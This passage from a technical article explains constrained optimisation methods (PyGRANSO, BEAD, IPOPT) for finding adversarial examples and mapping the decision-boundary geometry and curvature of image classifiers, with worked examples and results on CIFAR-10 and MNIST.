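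PyGRANSO's main strength is that it accepts unusual distances. One example is a perceptual distance, which compares a second network's responses to two images rather than their pixels. Earlier attacks had used a perceptual limit of 0.5. PyGRANSO found adversarial examples well within this limit for all 85 ImageNet images tested. When it searched within the limit on the full validation set, it succeeded on every image, while the best earlier attack succeeded on 97.0%.

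### Successors to PyGRANSO

The PyTorch library *Cooper* (2025) also solves constrained problems with neural networks. It updates the solution and the multipliers with gradient steps, which suit its stated focus on deep learning with gradients estimated from small batches of data. Its methods also apply to general non-convex problems, but computing precise distances for single images is not its focus.

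*Branch-Extended Automatic Differentiation* (Hückelheim, Larson and Menickelly, 2026) gives the solver more information near kinks, where ordinary automatic differentiation returns only the slope on the current side. The paper's program, BEAD, records which branch each maximum or absolute value takes, then recalculates the gradient for nearby alternative branches.

In the two-neuron network at x = 0.01, ordinary differentiation gives a slope of −1, so a search would move right, towards the flip point at 3. BEAD also finds the slope of 2 that applies just left of zero. Once past zero, moving left lowers g twice as fast as moving right does, and it leads to the closer flip point at −1.5. From x = 0.5, the kink at zero is too far away to detect with a small tolerance, so the search would still move right.

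BEAD treats every kink separately, so it can return combinations that never occur. At x = 0.01 it would also include both neurons active, with a slope of 1, and both inactive, with a slope of 0. Twenty neurons near their kinks give about a million combinations, so full enumeration is impractical for a large image network. Hückelheim and colleagues tested BEAD with PyGRANSO on two small problems, where it fixed failures or greatly reduced function evaluations. They propose sampling the combinations in future versions.

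### Fifty perpendicular directions

Paiton and colleagues used IPOPT to find more than one nearby boundary point per image. They studied 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, ten from each class, mainly with two ResNet-50 networks. One had ordinary training and the other adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. After finding a short change δ₁ that alters the label, they searched for another at a right angle to it, then a third at right angles to both, and so on up to fifty. For the m-th change they solve

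minimise 1/L(x + δ_m) + κ‖δ_m‖

subject to a wrong class scoring higher than the correct one, every pixel staying within its limits, and δ_k·δ_m = 0 for all earlier changes δ_k.

L is the cross-entropy loss of the correct class, the negative logarithm of its softmax score. The first term favours more confident mistakes, so κ must be large enough to keep the solution near the boundary. For the linear classifier g(a, b) = 3a + 4b − 5 and the input (2, 1), the first solution is the closest flip point only if κ is at least 5.2. With κ = 1, the solver would reach a point at distance 1.39 instead of 1. Paiton and colleagues choose κ by binary search. Since the constraints already require a wrong label, minimising the distance alone would avoid the problem.

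A constrained solver can keep image changes perpendicular to each other while also keeping pixel values within their limits. Some earlier studies built perpendicular changes first and then clipped pixel values to the limits, which changes the angles. For example, the changes (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but reducing the second to (0.5, −1) makes the angle about 108°. When Paiton and colleagues repeated one such method on 100 MNIST images, no pair of changes remained exactly perpendicular.

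IPOPT found all fifty directions for every CIFAR-10 image. Their accuracy figures give the share of images whose boundary point lies beyond a certain distance in each direction:

| Training | Distance | 1st direction | 2nd | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 54% | 66% | 83% | 88% |
| Ordinary | 0.25 | 2% | 5% | 8% | 11% |
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 0.5 | 72% | 93% | 96% | 96% |
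| Adversarial | 1 | 40% | 60% | 72% | 81% |
| Adversarial | 2 | 3% | 6% | 15% | 19% |

With ordinary training, the tenth direction reaches the boundary within 0.25 for 89% of the images. The distance grows fastest over the first few directions, then more slowly up to the fiftieth. Adversarial training moves the boundary several times farther away, but the distance still grows slowly after the first few directions. A much larger network, WideResNet-70, gave similar results, so the training method mattered more than the architecture.

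The boundary must bend or have further pieces nearby to provide fifty such directions. If it were flat, the first direction would point straight at it, and every perpendicular direction would run parallel to it and never cross it. Nine flat boundaries, one for each rival class, could provide at most nine directions, assuming exact searches and no interference from pixel limits.

All these distances are upper bounds, since IPOPT may miss closer points. Choosing the directions one at a time can also make the later ones longer than necessary. For example, if the boundary is flat and at distance 1, the first direction chosen points straight at it, and no direction perpendicular to that one reaches the boundary. But two directions perpendicular to each other, each at 45° to the first, would both cross the boundary at distance 1.41. There may therefore be more short directions than the search found.

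The boundary also tends to stay close between the fifty directions. Paiton and colleagues drew 100 random mixtures of these directions and located the boundary along each. However, they left out crossings beyond the pixel limits, which excluded up to 60% of the mixtures for the ordinary network. The omitted crossings are probably farther away, so the boundary may be less uniformly close than the remaining distances suggest.

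Pixel limits caused more trouble on MNIST, where many pixels are already black or white. For more than 95% of the digit images, IPOPT found fewer than 30 directions.

### Measuring curvature

The curvature of the boundary in a direction v along its surface is

−vᵀHv / ‖∇g‖,

where v has length 1 and H is the matrix of second derivatives of g. As before, it is positive where the boundary bends towards the input. For the parabola g(a, b) = b − a² at the flip point (1, 1), v is (1, 2)/√5, the curvature is 0.179, and the radius of curvature is 1/0.179, or about 5.6, as found in the first section.

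Adversarial training made the boundary flatter near CIFAR-10 images, both overall and within the subspaces formed by the short directions. The boundary was more curved in these subspaces than in random ones. On average, an ordinary network's boundary bends away from the image. This is consistent with fifty short directions because the average covers 3,071 directions along the boundary, and a few dozen can behave very differently. Overall curvature was higher on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, but within the short-direction subspaces the adversarially trained network's boundary was more curved on MNIST.

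Paiton and colleagues also report that earlier formulas give wrong curvatures on spheres. This criticism is too strong for the formula from Poole and colleagues. On a sphere of radius 1, its average error is 0.5 in two dimensions, 0.2 in five and 0.1 in ten, which is exactly what one extra zero would produce if every other curvature were correct. The extra zero comes from including the direction perpendicular to the surface, which has no curvature, and dropping it corrects the formula. A second formula, from a thesis by Moosavi-Dezfooli, omits a normalisation and has much larger errors.

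### What one flip point leaves out

When changes in many other directions are almost as short, the distance to the closest flip point is still meaningful, but the change to the input that reaches it is less informative. A different solver or a slightly different network could lead to another change of nearly the same length. Liang and colleagues found that PyGRANSO's solutions varied more than FAB's in how many pixels they altered substantially, even when both minimised the same distance. An explanation based on the pixels altered in one solution may therefore reflect an arbitrary choice among many.

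The nearest rival class can be misleading for the same reason. The fifty directions often lead to several other classes. For ResNet-50, adversarial training spread the directions more evenly among these classes for eight of the ten original classes. Listing the nearest distance to each rival class, as Yousefzadeh and O'Leary did for digits, preserves information about the other classes but still gives only one direction per class.

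The number of short directions also affects how much random noise an image can withstand. Noise spread evenly over 3,072 input values has only about 13% of its length within a given set of fifty perpendicular directions, so it typically needs a total length of about 2 to move the image 0.25 within that set. An image can therefore withstand a fair amount of random noise even when the boundary is close in all fifty directions. If only one direction were short, the noise would need a length of about 14 to move the image that far along it.
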